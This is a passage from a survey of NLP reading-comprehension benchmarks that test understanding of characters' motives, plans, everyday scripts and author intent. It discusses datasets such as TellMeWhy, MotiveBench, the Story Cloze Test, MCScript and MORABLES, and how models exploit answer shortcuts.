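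The group then reworded 556 questions on fiction to remove words that the question and right answer shared with the text. BERT's accuracy on belief questions fell by 39 points to 31%, the largest drop for any question type. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only about 60 questions per type, but BERT had evidently relied on matching words to answer questions about what characters think.

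Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer to 46.8% of causality questions, because workers tended to explain the right answer fully but not the wrong ones. Questions about motives are especially prone to this problem, since a good reason usually takes more words than a bad one.

### When the answer is not in the story

Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021) avoided multiple-choice options in *TellMeWhy* by asking for answers in free wording. A program turned sentences from ROCStories into questions, such as "Why did Cam order a pizza?" from a sentence about Cam ordering a pizza. Three workers answered each of the 30,519 questions and marked whether the story contained the answer. For 28.8% of the questions, at least two of the three found no answer in the text. The share was 55.0% for questions about the first action in a story, since nothing comes before it to explain it.

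Other workers judged about 95% of the human answers valid. T5 and UnifiedQA, two of the better language models of the time, gave valid answers much less often, even after training on the dataset, and did worst when the answer was not in the story. They had mostly learned to copy words from the story. In 59% of T5's answers, over 90% of the words came from the story, compared with 35% of people's answers.

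Two examples in *TellMeWhy* suggest that questions with no answer in the text are not always a good test of whether a system understands motives. In one, Cam orders a pizza, but the shop forgets to slice it and Cam has to use a kitchen knife. The reference answer to why Cam ordered it is that Cam was hungry, which anyone would say without reading the story. In the other, Rudy is convinced that all bottled water tastes the same. He buys several popular brands, sets them out on a table and spends hours tasting them. The reference answer to why he bought them is that he wanted to do a taste test. Someone who saw only that question couldn't even tell what he bought, so they would have to read the story to infer his motive.

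The main objection to tests of motive is that when a character's motive is typical, common knowledge supplies the answer and the passage isn't needed. Readers know that people eat because they are hungry and go to bed because they are tired, and language models have learned this too.

A contrast set could avoid this problem. In a second version of Nadia's story, she skips lunch and dinner to finish an essay, walks to the noodle bar at nine, orders soup and eats all of it. Both versions ask why she went there, and the options are that she was hungry, wanted to see whether Tom worked there, wanted to get out of the rain, or had arranged to meet a friend. A system that doesn't see the passage will choose hunger both times. It would score 100% on a test made up of stories like the essay version, but zero if it got credit only for answering both versions correctly.

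The test needs both versions because, if every story had a surprising motive, a system trained on examples of the test could learn to avoid the most likely option.

A question about a character's motive can test reading even when the motive is typical, as long as the reader needs the passage to answer it. For example, someone might clean a cupboard to make room for food or to get rid of a former partner's things. Both reasons are ordinary, so general knowledge isn't enough to tell which one applies. A test can use either an untypical motive or a choice between several equally typical ones.

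Readers need stock knowledge too, so using it is not cheating, and Cam probably was hungry. A correct answer about Cam is evidence that a system has this knowledge, but not that it can tell when a story departs from it.

### Tests written with language models

Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) designed *MotiveBench* partly because they thought systems could pass earlier tests by matching patterns. Each of its 200 scenarios describes a person and a situation in about 100 tokens, compared with about 20 in an older test of social common sense. Each scenario has three questions. The system infers the motive from the behaviour in one and the behaviour from the motive in another. In the hardest, it has to supply both. Language models drafted the 600 questions from Amazon reviews, blog posts and invented personal profiles, and other models criticised the drafts. The researchers then edited the questions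 by hand, spending about six minutes on each.

In one scenario, Samantha, a country singer with deep roots in her community, is touring Texas barbecue restaurants with local cooks. The question is what she will probably do next, and why. According to the answer key, she will write an emotional ballad about the experience to feel closer to her community. GPT-4o chose a community concert to raise money for local causes. The researchers call this overly idealistic, because nothing in the scenario points to fundraising. The criticism is fair, but a reader could defend either answer. Hamilton and colleagues count character motivation among the things careful readers can disagree about.

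GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models, with 80.9%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six options. People agreed with the answer key 93% of the time, and the researchers then corrected the questions that had caused disagreement. The difference between 81% and 93% is hard to interpret. The researchers had strong models answer the draft questions and used the results to pick a balanced mix of easy, medium and difficult ones, so the models' scores depend partly on how many difficult questions were kept. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

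Models did worst on motives to do with love and belonging, averaging 68% across ten of the stronger models, and best on physical needs, at 79%. Rashkin and colleagues found the same advantage for physical needs in 2018 with much weaker systems. General knowledge of why people do things is a plausible reason for both results, since people cook meals for few reasons but phone a sister for many.

Yong and colleagues also compared models' rankings on *MotiveBench* with their rankings on general abilities such as mathematics, coding and language. The average correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the models differ mostly in general ability and much less in a particular skill with motives. Yong and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that their test measures something distinct.

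### Following a goal through a story

Three of these datasets (Rashkin's annotations, GLUCOSE and *TellMeWhy*) use stories from ROCStories, where a goal rarely has more than four sentences to develop. Rashkin and colleagues come closest to testing whether a system tracks goals, because they labelled each character's motives and feelings at every step. But a system can get most of its marks from the current sentence alone. *MotiveBench* scenarios each describe a single moment rather than a story.

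Schools have tested goal tracking for longer than benchmarks have. Sang and colleagues recount that education researchers often assess children's understanding of a story through its main character, setting, problem, attempted solution and final solution. The last three trace a goal from start to finish. Education experts rather than online workers wrote the questions for FairytaleQA (2022), a benchmark built on children's stories. In principle, experts are a better source of questions about goals, since teachers have reason to check whether a child followed what the hero was trying to do. FairytaleQA's stories are still short compared with novels.

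The closest thing to a book-length test of understanding characters' goals is a writing task. In *Think Before you Write*, Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026) had models read an entire novel or play, often around 100,000 words, and describe a character. A good description combines facts scattered through the book, which may include what the character wants. The researchers trained a second model to go through the book in chunks and write questions and answers about the character's role, relationships, personality and part in events, which made the descriptions more accurate and informative. However, their list of question types has no category for goals, and a good description can leave out when a character took up or abandoned one. They also measured how well a model does with only the character's name and the book's title, to check whether it was relying on memory of the book.

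Tracking a goal also requires tracking what the character believes. If Tom has swapped his Thursday shift for a Friday one, Nadia will still go on Thursday, because she doesn't know. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. They commonly test it in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. They then ask the child where Sally will look for it. Most children can reason about such false beliefs by about age five.

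Hamilton and colleagues treat characters' emotions and motives as theory-of-mind tasks, and list OpenToM and FANToM alongside *MotiveBench* among the benchmarks on characters. Results from 2023 and 2024 were mixed. Yong and colleagues describe one study in which GPT-4 did very well on false beliefs, hints and misdirection but struggled to recognise a social blunder, and another in which small changes to a story drastically changed the models' answers, even though its logic stayed the same. This resembles the problem with Cam's pizza. The Sally and Anne puzzle is so well known that a model may have learned its answer as a fact, much as it has learned that hungry people order pizza.

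### Would the plan work?

Plans have received less attention than motives. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell which steps of a plan depend on which. It uses 57 recipes from a collection in which annotators had already recorded these dependencies. In a recipe for strawberry shortcakes, the cook puts the dough on a baking tray in step 8 and moves the baked cakes to a rack in step 10. Step 8 must come before step 10, because the cakes can't cool before they have been in the oven. But the cook doesn't have to add the sugar in step 7 before beating the cream in step 12, because the sugar goes into the dough and the cream is for the filling.

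Half of the 2,840 questions are about steps that depend on each other, and the other half are about steps that don't. The overall score averages the F1 scores for the two halves, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Model and instruction | Dependent pairs recognised | Independent pairs recognised | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 92% | 19% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, answer then explanation | 86% | 57% | 0.70 |
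| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 76% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer then explanation | 97% | 44% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer only | 77% | 37% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer then explanation | 93% | 54% | 0.73 |

When GPT-4o gave only an answer, it usually said that one step depended on the other, whether or not it did. Lal and colleagues suspect that the models used the order of the steps as a shortcut, assuming that a step listed earlier must be done earlier. The models also contradicted themselves when the question was reversed, for example from whether step 8 must come before step 10 to whether step 10 must come after step 8. On a sample of questions, people rated the best models' explanations about 3.8 out of 5. When the researchers scored explanations for wrong answers as zero, the highest average fell to 2.9. A plausible explanation was therefore weak evidence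 that the model had understood the plan.

Asking for an explanation after the answer helped most models, and worked better than asking them to reason first. This is odd, since a later explanation can't have guided the answer. Reasoning first did not help in two of the other tests either. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score on *MotiveBench* from 80.9% to 76.3%, and Yong and colleagues think it led models to give too much weight to logical neatness where people go by the situation. Papoudakis and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B described characters more accurately with its built-in reasoning switched off. The models in the first two tests date from 2024 or earlier, and Qwen3-8B is small, so the largest current models may well behave differently.

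Recipes are also an easy case in one respect, because their plans work. A character's plan may fail, and a reader often has to see this before the character does. Mr. Green's plan to let the old man guide him to the hotel is sensible given what he knows. To judge it correctly, a reader has to notice that it depends on the old man wanting to go there too. A recipe contains nobody whose goals could conflict with the cook's, so a model could answer every question in *CAT-BENCH* correctly without considering such conflicts.

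## Do benchmarks test script knowledge?

Unlike a character's plan, a script is something the reader already knows, which makes it awkward to test. A system needs script knowledge to fill in what a story leaves out, but that knowledge may also let it answer the questions without reading the story. All the main tests of script knowledge since 2008 have had some version of this problem.

### Guessing a missing event

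Early story-understanding programs used scripts that researchers wrote by hand. In *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, Chambers and Jurafsky (2008) tried to learn similar knowledge automatically from newspaper text. To measure how well this worked, they devised the narrative cloze, a test in which a system has to predict the event missing from a sequence.

Each sequence follows one person. In one example, from a report on an American football game, McCann threw two interceptions, Toledo pulled McCann aside and told him he would start, and McCann completed his first two passes. This becomes five events, each made up of a verb and McCann's grammatical role. If "threw" is the missing event, the system has to use the other four to produce a ranked list of guesses.

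Chambers and Jurafsky's own system ranks guesses by the strength of their association with the known events. For two events a and b, the association (called pointwise mutual information, or PMI) is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here P(a) and P(b) are how often each event occurs, and P(a, b) is how often the two involve the same person in one article. As an invented example, suppose convictions and prison sentences each make up 1% of events. If the two were unrelated, about 0.01% of pairs would combine them. If the real share is 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. The system scores a candidate event by adding up its PMI with every known event. For a person who had pleaded, admitted something and been convicted, its top guesses were being sentenced, paroled and fired.

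Chambers and Jurafsky trained the system on about a million news articles and tested it on 740 events from 69 others. On average, it ranked the correct verb at position 1,160 in a list of about 9,000. A simpler system that ignored who took part in the events ranked it at 1,826 on average. Following one person through the events helped, but the average was still far from the top of the list. Chambers and Jurafsky did not claim that people could solve these items, and offered the test only as a way to compare systems.

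Later researchers found that a system could get a very strong score on the narrative cloze test by always guessing the most frequent events, such as the person saying something (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016, *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*). PMI doesn't favor common events, because it divides by how often each event occurs. But the missing event is often a common one, so a list of frequent verbs works well even if it ignores the sequence.

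The narrative cloze is also a weak test of reading, because the system sees a handful of verbs and no story. The events come from news articles, which rarely describe everyday activities like baking a cake.

### Choosing the right ending

Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted a replacement that used whole sentences about everyday life. In their Story Cloze Test, a system gets the first four sentences of a five-sentence story from the ROCStories collection and chooses between two endings. Online workers wrote a right and a wrong ending for each of 13,500 stories. The wrong ending had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Three other workers rated every completed story, and the researchers kept only the 3,742 cases in which all three gave the right ending the top score and the wrong ending the middle one.

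In one item, Tom and Sheryl have been together for two years and go to a carnival, where Tom gets down on one knee at the Ferris wheel. In the right ending he asks her to marry him, and in the wrong one he wipes mud off his boot. The reader has to recognise the script for a marriage proposal from a single gesture. In another item, Jim runs up a $10,000 debt on his first credit card and realises he was foolish. The two endings are that he makes a plan to repay it or opens another card. Script knowledge alone is less help here, since people in debt do open new cards, but Jim's regret makes the repayment plan the right ending.

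The best of the original systems chose the correct ending on the Story Cloze Test 58.5% of the time, while always picking the first ending would have scored 51.3%. Chambers and Jurafsky's method scored slightly below 51.3%, even after training on ROCStories. It used only verbs and grammatical roles, so it could not distinguish going to a homeless shelter from going to the beach. The test's designers concluded that any model that did well on it would show some deeper understanding of stories.

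A system can often choose the right ending in the Story Cloze Test without reading the story. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) built a simple classifier that chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without seeing the first four sentences. The same worker had written both endings of a pair, so differences between writers could not explain the result. But people write differently when they have to make up something that doesn't fit. The wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words against 8.75), had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates". The right endings more often had exclamation marks.

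Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, independently got almost the same score using only the endings, and estimated that people could reach 78% that way.

| Who answered | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2016 | Story and endings | 58.5% |
| Schwartz and colleagues' language model | Story and endings | 67.7% |
| Schwartz and colleagues' style classifier | Endings only | 72.4% |
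| Cai and colleagues' system | Endings only | 72.5% |
| Style classifier and language model together | Story and endings | 75.2% |
| People | Endings only | 78% |
| People | Story and endings | 100% |

People could therefore get more than half of their advantage over guessing without reading the story. Cai and colleagues traced the clues to sentiment, negation and how likely an ending is in general. Judging that likelihood takes knowledge about the world, so the clues are not all stylistic. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier replaced most content words with their parts of speech, but it also used four-character sequences, which can pick up a content word like "hate". People scored perfectly with the story largely because of how the researchers selected the items.

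The designers had tried to rule out shortcuts by running nine baselines, several of them very simple, and most did little better than chance. But none had trained on wrong endings, because the training set contains only complete original stories. According to *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018), many later researchers ignored the training set and trained on the validation set, which has both kinds of ending. A system trained that way can learn how wrong endings tend to be worded. A partial-input baseline is therefore good evidence against shortcuts only if it could train on the same data as the systems being evaluated.

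In 2018 a group that included Mostafazadeh released a revised version of the test, with new endings collected under instructions meant to reduce these differences. The best model on the original test did worse on the new one. The revision made the style of an ending less useful for identifying the right one, but the right ending was still the one people would expect.

### Questions about what a story leaves out

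In *MCScript*, Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) tested script knowledge with reading questions. They chose 110 everyday activities, such as planting a tree or taking a bus, and had online workers write roughly 20 stories on each, as if explaining the activity to a child. The resulting stories are simple and spell out many of the steps.

The researchers needed three attempts to get questions that required script knowledge. In the first, question writers saw the story and stuck too closely to its wording. In the second, the researchers reused questions from one story with another story about the same activity, but most of the questions no longer made sense. In the third, they told the writers only the activity and showed them no story. For each question and story, five other workers then decided whether the answer came from the story or from common knowledge, and wrote a right and a wrong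 answer.

In one story, the narrator buys an oak at a garden store and plants it at home. One question is whether the narrator dug the hole with a shovel or with bare hands. The story never mentions digging, so the reader has to know how people plant trees. Of the dataset's 13,939 questions, 27.4% needed this kind of script knowledge. People answered 98.2% of the test questions correctly, and the best baseline system answered 72.0%.

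Because the writers had not seen the stories, many of their questions have the same answer regardless of the story. The answer to "Where did they make the scrambled eggs?" is almost always "on the stove". The best baseline did better on script questions (75.2%) than on questions whose answers were in the text (70.9%), and Ostermann and colleagues suspected it had memorised the typical answers.

Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, tested how well a system could answer questions without the story. Their system was right 71.9% of the time when given only the two possible answers, and 73.2% when given the question as well. Their full system, which also read the story, scored 85.1% on the same questions. About two-thirds of its advantage over guessing could therefore be achieved without the story.

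*SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Ostermann, Roth and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition based on MCScript. The organisers wanted to measure how much script and other everyday knowledge helps a reading system. The best system scored 84%. Only three of the 11 teams that described their systems used any collection of such knowledge. The winner was one of them and gained almost one percentage point from it. Only one team used data about scripts in its final system, for a gain of at most 0.3 points. For 19.3% of the questions, all 11 systems gave the right answer. Many of these questions had standard answers, such as whether pumping up the tyres took a few minutes or a few hours.

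### Hiding a sentence from the story

Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) changed how they collected the questions for *MCScript2.0*. They kept the old stories, added 90 new activities and selected every fourth sentence of each story, skipping any that were too long or had too little content. Workers saw the whole story and wrote questions about the people, things or events in the selected sentences. The researchers then deleted those sentences, and a new group of workers had to answer from what remained, using common sense where necessary.

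Their main example is about baking a cake. The narrator gathers the ingredients, preheats the oven and takes out the utensils, then mixes a batter and pours it into a pan. The remaining text doesn't mention anyone putting the pan in the oven. It next mentions the oven when the cake has finished baking, and the narrator pushes a knife into the cake to see if it is done.

One question about a baking story is when the characters put the pan in the oven, and the options are "after mixing the batter" and "after eating the cake". Someone who knows how people bake can place the missing step between pouring the batter and testing the cake. Another question is whether they put the cake mix or the utensils in the oven. The story mentions the utensils right after the oven, so a system that looks for nearby words might choose them. A reader who knows the baking script will know that the utensils are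 tools and the mix goes in the oven.

The questions depend on an event that the text leaves out, but someone who saw only the questions and options would get both right. They would know that people bake a cake before eating it and rarely bake their utensils.

| | MCScript | MCScript2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 110 | 200 |
| Stories | 2,119 | 3,487 |
| Questions | 13,939 | 19,821 |
| Questions needing script knowledge | 27.4% | 50% |
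| Human accuracy | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Best system when the dataset came out | 72.0% | 72% |
| Best system in the later competition | 84% | 90.6% |

MCScript2.0 was harder for the systems of the time. A version of the system that had won the 2018 competition scored 80% on MCScript and 72% on MCScript2.0, and its score on script questions fell from 79% to 67%. Only about a third of the overall drop came from the new questions, and the rest came from how the wrong answers were chosen. The researchers had up to five candidate wrong answers for each question and used the one that was hardest for a simple word-based classifier to tell from the right one. This removes some shortcuts in the wording but doesn't make the story any more necessary for answering. None of the three systems in the paper was a partial-input baseline, so it is not clear how much the stories contributed.

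### Knowledge from outside the test

A system soon did well on the harder test. Later in 2019, Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)* on a competition that used MCScript2.0. The winner, a system built on the language model XLNet, answered 90.6% of all the questions and 90.3% of the script questions correctly. It used no separate collection of everyday knowledge. The organisers found that many of its errors were on the usual order of events.

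Both competitions included some activities that appeared only in the test set. In 2018 the winner scored 84% overall but 79% on these unfamiliar activities. In 2019 the winner, which used XLNet, scored 91.5% on them, slightly better than it did overall. There were only five such activities, but the difference suggests that the earlier systems had learned partly from other stories about the same activity, while XLNet had already learned how most activities go from the general text it was trained on. The organisers called for new datasets on which such training would be less of an advantage.

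XLNet closed only 27% of the gap between chance and the human score on Dunietz and colleagues' questions. On the script questions in MCScript2.0, the winning system closed roughly 85% of the equivalent gap. The comparison is rough, because the winner had trained on about 14,000 questions from the same dataset, while Dunietz and colleagues' version of XLNet had not trained on any of their questions. But most of their questions were about causes and motives in a particular story, which a reader can't answer from general knowledge of activities alone.

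Nobody seems to have published MCScript2.0 scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The 2019 winner already scored within seven points of people, so the test has little room left to distinguish newer models.

Recent work tests knowledge of events more directly, without a passage. For *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had language models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who does something and range from plausible to implausible. In one set, the person who catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalkeeper (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

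With a detailed prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a fully acceptable set for 28.3% of 60 verbs, and for 75.0% when it could revise its work after feedback. GPT-5.1 was also the main judge, so these figures may be too high, although its ratings agreed with those of eight human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The hard cases were events like the hockey player's, which the best judge classified correctly only 57% of the time. People also disagreed most about events near this boundary, so the score may be low partly because the question has no clear answer.

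*SCEDIT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's script changes when a fact behind it changes. It replaces a fact stored in a model, such as which company makes the Porsche Panamera, then checks whether the new fact carries over into instructions for tasks such as booking a service for the car. With an editing method called MEMIT, Meta's Llama 3 preferred the new fact in 98.6% of direct prompts, but in only 58.9% of prompts that stopped partway through a set of instructions. GPT-4 had written those instructions based on the old fact, so the earlier steps may have pointed towards the old answer. The models are also old, and the paper tests editing, not reading. Still, it shows that a model can take in a changed fact but fail to apply it in a familiar procedure, which is the kind of error a reading test should look for.

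### Stories that depart from the script

A system that always chose the most typical event would do well on all of these tests. In the Story Cloze Test, the right ending is the one that raters found most sensible. In the narrative cloze, the missing event may be unusual, but the system can seldom infer this from the other events.

MCScript2.0 goes further and tends to remove departures from the script. One of its stories is about packing for a camping trip, and readers must choose whether the drinks went in a cooler or a sleeping bag. Suppose the sentence deleted from this story had said that the camper carried the drinks in a bucket. The workers who wrote the answers couldn't see that sentence, and most would probably have written "a cooler". The researchers took the most common answer as correct, so the answer key would have contradicted the original story. Workers could mark the answer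 as unknown, and the researchers dropped questions that too few workers could answer, but this also removes the unusual event from the test.

The idea of testing readers with departures from a script is older than any of these benchmarks. In a 1980 essay about Schank's story-understanding programs, the philosopher John Searle described two stories about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. In one, the hamburger arrives burnt and the man storms out without paying. In the other, he is pleased with it and leaves a large tip. The reader is asked whether he ate the hamburger, which neither story mentions. A reader who relied only on the restaurant script would answer yes for both, while one who noticed what happened would answer no for the first.

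This is effectively a contrast set, and designers could make many more from the existing data. For example, they could pair the MCScript question about scrambled eggs with a new story in which the gas is off, so the narrator cracks the eggs into a mug and watches it turn behind a glass door. The answer would then be the microwave, though the story never mentions one. Gardner and colleagues found that such edits are quick to make. The test also has to keep the original, as with the two versions of Nadia's story.

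No large-scale test of this kind seems to exist for scripts. Hamilton and colleagues' survey lists no ready-to-run benchmark in the category closest to scripts. The nearest thing in other reading tests is the contrast set for DROP, which includes reordered events.

As in any contrast set, the change also has to matter later in the story. If a story states that the customer paid before eating, a system can answer "When did he pay?" by finding that sentence. "Why did he leave without asking for the bill?" is a better question. Under the usual script, he seems to be trying to avoid paying, but a reader who has kept track of the change knows that he had already paid.

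It helps if the change is fairly ordinary. A ballerina catching the ball would stand out to any system that can estimate how likely events are, whereas referees do sometimes pick up the ball. Baghel and colleagues' results suggest that people will disagree about how unusual a mild departure is, but this does not make the answer key unreliable if the story leaves no doubt about what happened.

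## Do benchmarks test what the author meant?

Goals, plans and scripts are part of the world inside a story, while author intent belongs to the person who wrote it. Test questions can cover at least three aspects of author intent. Attitude is what the writer thinks of the subject or the characters. Theme is the general point of the text, such as the moral of a fable. Purpose is why the writer wrote the text or put a particular thing in it. In the story about Mr. Green and the hotel, the writer seems more amused by the old man than angry with him. The theme might be that people who offer help may be helping themselves, and the purpose was presumably to entertain.

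A reader can follow every sentence of a text and still miss what the author meant. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* seriously suggests that poor families in Ireland sell their children to the rich as food. Swift meant this as a satire on heartless attitudes to the poor, but the narrator never says so.

### Does the question have a right answer?

A test of author intent needs an answer key, and scholars have argued since the 1940s about whose word should count. The literary critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley opened the debate with *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), which argues that critics should not judge a poem by what its author intended. They reason that a critic needs to look outside the poem for the poet's intention only if the poet failed to carry it out, because a successful poem shows what he was trying to do.

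Their best-known example is a line by T. S. Eliot in which the speaker, Prufrock, has heard mermaids singing. The line resembles one by John Donne, and Eliot was still alive, so a critic could have written to ask whether he had Donne in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley held that his reply would have nothing to do with the poem, and that the critic should ask instead whether the echo makes sense in it. They also wanted readers to attribute the attitudes in a poem to its speaker, and to the author only as a guess about the author's life. But they made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly infer the intention behind them. News reports, adverts and product reviews seem to be practical messages.

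The main reply came from E. D. Hirsch in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, Hirsch argued that the conventions of language often allow several meanings, and that the author's intention determines which is correct. On this view, if the intention fits none of the possible meanings, the work has no meaning, a result that later defenders of intention tried to avoid.

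Irony is the hardest case for Wimsatt and Beardsley. When Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, many readers took it for a sincere attack on the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The only reason to call it ironic seems to be that Defoe meant it that way. Beardsley later replied that a text is ironic only if its author could imagine someone taking it ironically, which concedes that irony depends partly on the author's thoughts.

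A compromise called hypothetical intentionalism holds that a work means whatever a suitable audience would most reasonably take its author to have intended, given the public facts about the author and the work. William Tolhurst proposed in 1979 that this audience is the one the author was addressing. Jerrold Levinson later replaced it with an ideal, well-informed audience, because an author might address a few friends who share private information. On this view, Swift's pamphlet is a satire because informed readers of the time would have recognised it as one. Critics object that the audience's best guess stands even if the author's diary later proves it wrong. Levinson accepts this, and distinguishes what the author meant from what the work means.

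A test designer has to choose between these views, at least implicitly. If Hirsch is right, the designer should ask the author. A hypothetical intentionalist would ask well-informed readers and give the tested system the same background. A follower of Wimsatt and Beardsley would accept questions about the intent of a news report but reword questions about a poet's intent as questions about what the poem conveys.

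### What exams ask about the writer

School exams have long asked about writers, and RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students, brought such questions into machine reading. In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) describe attitude analysis questions, which ask what the author or a character thinks of somebody or something. They knew of no earlier large dataset with such questions.

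In the example passage, many people "optimistically thought" industry awards would encourage manufacturers to make quieter appliances. The question is what the author's attitude towards the awards was, and the options are suspicious, positive, enthusiastic and indifferent. No answer is marked, but "suspicious" seems right, because the author describes other people as optimistic in a way that suggests they were mistaken. A system that matched words would probably choose "positive". This is a good question, although a reader can answer it from a sentence or two.

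It is unclear how much of RACE is like this. Lai and colleagues had online workers sort 500 of its questions by the reasoning they required, and found that 59.2% needed inference from one or more sentences. They list attitude analysis among the most frequent kinds of inference but give no share for it. The published questions carry no labels, so the 200 attitude questions used in *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) had to be picked out by hand. The label that Sugawara and Inui's group gave to about a third of their RACE sample also covers questions about the best title or the main idea, so the share about the writer's attitude is probably much smaller.

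RACE also has questions about purpose. *PALRACE* (2021) divides a selection of the high-school questions into six types, one of which is always worded "What is the main purpose of the passage?" Because the wording never changes, it can't hint at the answer, although the options might. Questions about the purpose of one part of a text are probably rarer in RACE than in the original exams. Lai and colleagues deleted every question containing the word "paragraph" because their dataset does not reliably preserve paragraph breaks, and this would have removed any question about why the writer included a particular paragraph.

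In all these cases the answer key comes from a teacher, so it is an informed reader's best guess about the writer. For expository passages that is usually good enough. Lai and colleagues checked a sample of questions of all types and judged that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer. The systems they tested in 2017 answered about 44% correctly, and XLNet had passed 80% by 2020. These scores cover all question types, so they do not show whether systems were better or worse at judging a writer's attitude than at answering other questions.

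### Morals and themes

Fables are a convenient source of questions about theme because they traditionally come with a moral, which can serve as the answer. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories, mostly from Aesop and the Western writers he influenced. They average 133 words, and each is paired with a moral credited to its author or translator. The task is to choose that moral from five options.

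In one fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to whoever removes it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for the reward, the wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head back. The moral is that one should expect no reward for serving the wicked.

Each of the four wrong options targets a different shortcut:

- the moral of another fable with similar characters
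- the moral of another fable, with character traits from this one added
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from a list of the characters' traits, without the story
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from the first tenth of the story

The most common mistake for nearly every model was choosing the wrong moral drawn from the opening of the story. Among the larger models, the next most common was choosing the moral based on traits. Both errors suggest that a model had identified the subject of the story without following the story to the end.

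The best models of 2024 chose the right moral about 85% of the time, but did much worse when Marcuzzo and colleagues changed the question format. In one version, the model had to judge each of the five morals separately as true or false. In another, "None of the other options" replaced the right moral and was always the correct choice.

| Model | Chose the right moral from five | Accepted the right moral as true | Share of accepted morals that were wrong | Chose "None of the other options" |
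|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 92.1% | 46.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 91.6% | 48.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 92.5% | 54.9% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 89.7% | 52.8% | 12.5% |

Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that the models match themes to events more than they reason about morals. The true/false results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a fable can support more than one moral. "Desperation can turn foes into allies" is a wrong option for the wolf and the crane, but it describes part of the story, and a reader might reasonably accept it on its own. The models' contradictions are more convincing evidence. In about 21% of the cases where GPT-4o chose a wrong moral over "None of the other options", it had already labelled that moral false. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure was about 38%.

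Five English-speaking graduates checked the items, with two checking each fable, and could select several morals if they seemed equally good. As a result, the researchers replaced a moral or an incorrect answer choice in 152 of the 709 fables. They also updated morals that reflected outdated values. This makes the test fairer to present-day readers, but the right answer for those fables may no longer be the lesson the author drew.

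Memorisation is a more serious problem, since the models have almost certainly seen the best-known fables together with their morals. Marcuzzo and colleagues disguised the fables in several ways. In one version, a volcano gives birth to a rat instead of a mountain to a mouse. Swapping characters lowered GPT-4o's score by only about two points, which could mean that it understood the fables or that it recognised their plots. The researchers also added an empty sentence, such as "A fact is a fact", before and after each story, and included morals matching those sentences among the answer options. With all the changes together, GPT-4o's score fell from 84.0% to 71.7%. A careful reader would be unlikely to take a fable's lesson from these added sentences, but nobody measured how people do on the altered items.

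Marcuzzo and colleagues say that new stories are the better remedy. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already used new stories, whose writers could say what they had meant. Nine experienced writers supplied 25 short stories never published online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised each story, and its writer rated the summaries from 1 to 4 on four qualities.

One of these qualities was analysis. A summary earned the top rating if it touched on some of the themes, feelings or interpretations the writer had hoped to communicate. GPT-4's summaries earned it 56% of the time, Claude's 43% and Llama's 20%. This is the most direct evidence on author intent in fiction, because the writers themselves rated the summaries. The standard was generous, though, since a summary had to convey only some of what the writer intended. Summaries with the top rating still contained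 more than one unsupported interpretation on average.

The writers sometimes rewarded interpretations they had not intended. One praised a summary because "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". Hirsch would have to count that analysis as an invention. Wimsatt and Beardsley would see it as evidence that the author is just one reader among others. So even when living authors are the judges, their ratings partly measure whether an interpretation is persuasive.

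The models often misread what the stories implied but did not state. In one story, a climber at a summit says "The cold settled into me", meaning that he or she died there. The model's summary had the climber deciding to stay. Summaries were also rated lower for stories with an unreliable narrator, whose account the reader is not supposed to trust. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude and less than 0.2 for the other two models. One such narrator describes himself as practical, says he wants a small, normal life, and meets a girl who he thinks is just like him. GPT-4 reported that the two shared a desire for a simple life, although the only evidence was the narrator's opinion. A reader who mistakes the narrator's view for fact in this way cannot work out what the writer thinks of the narrator.

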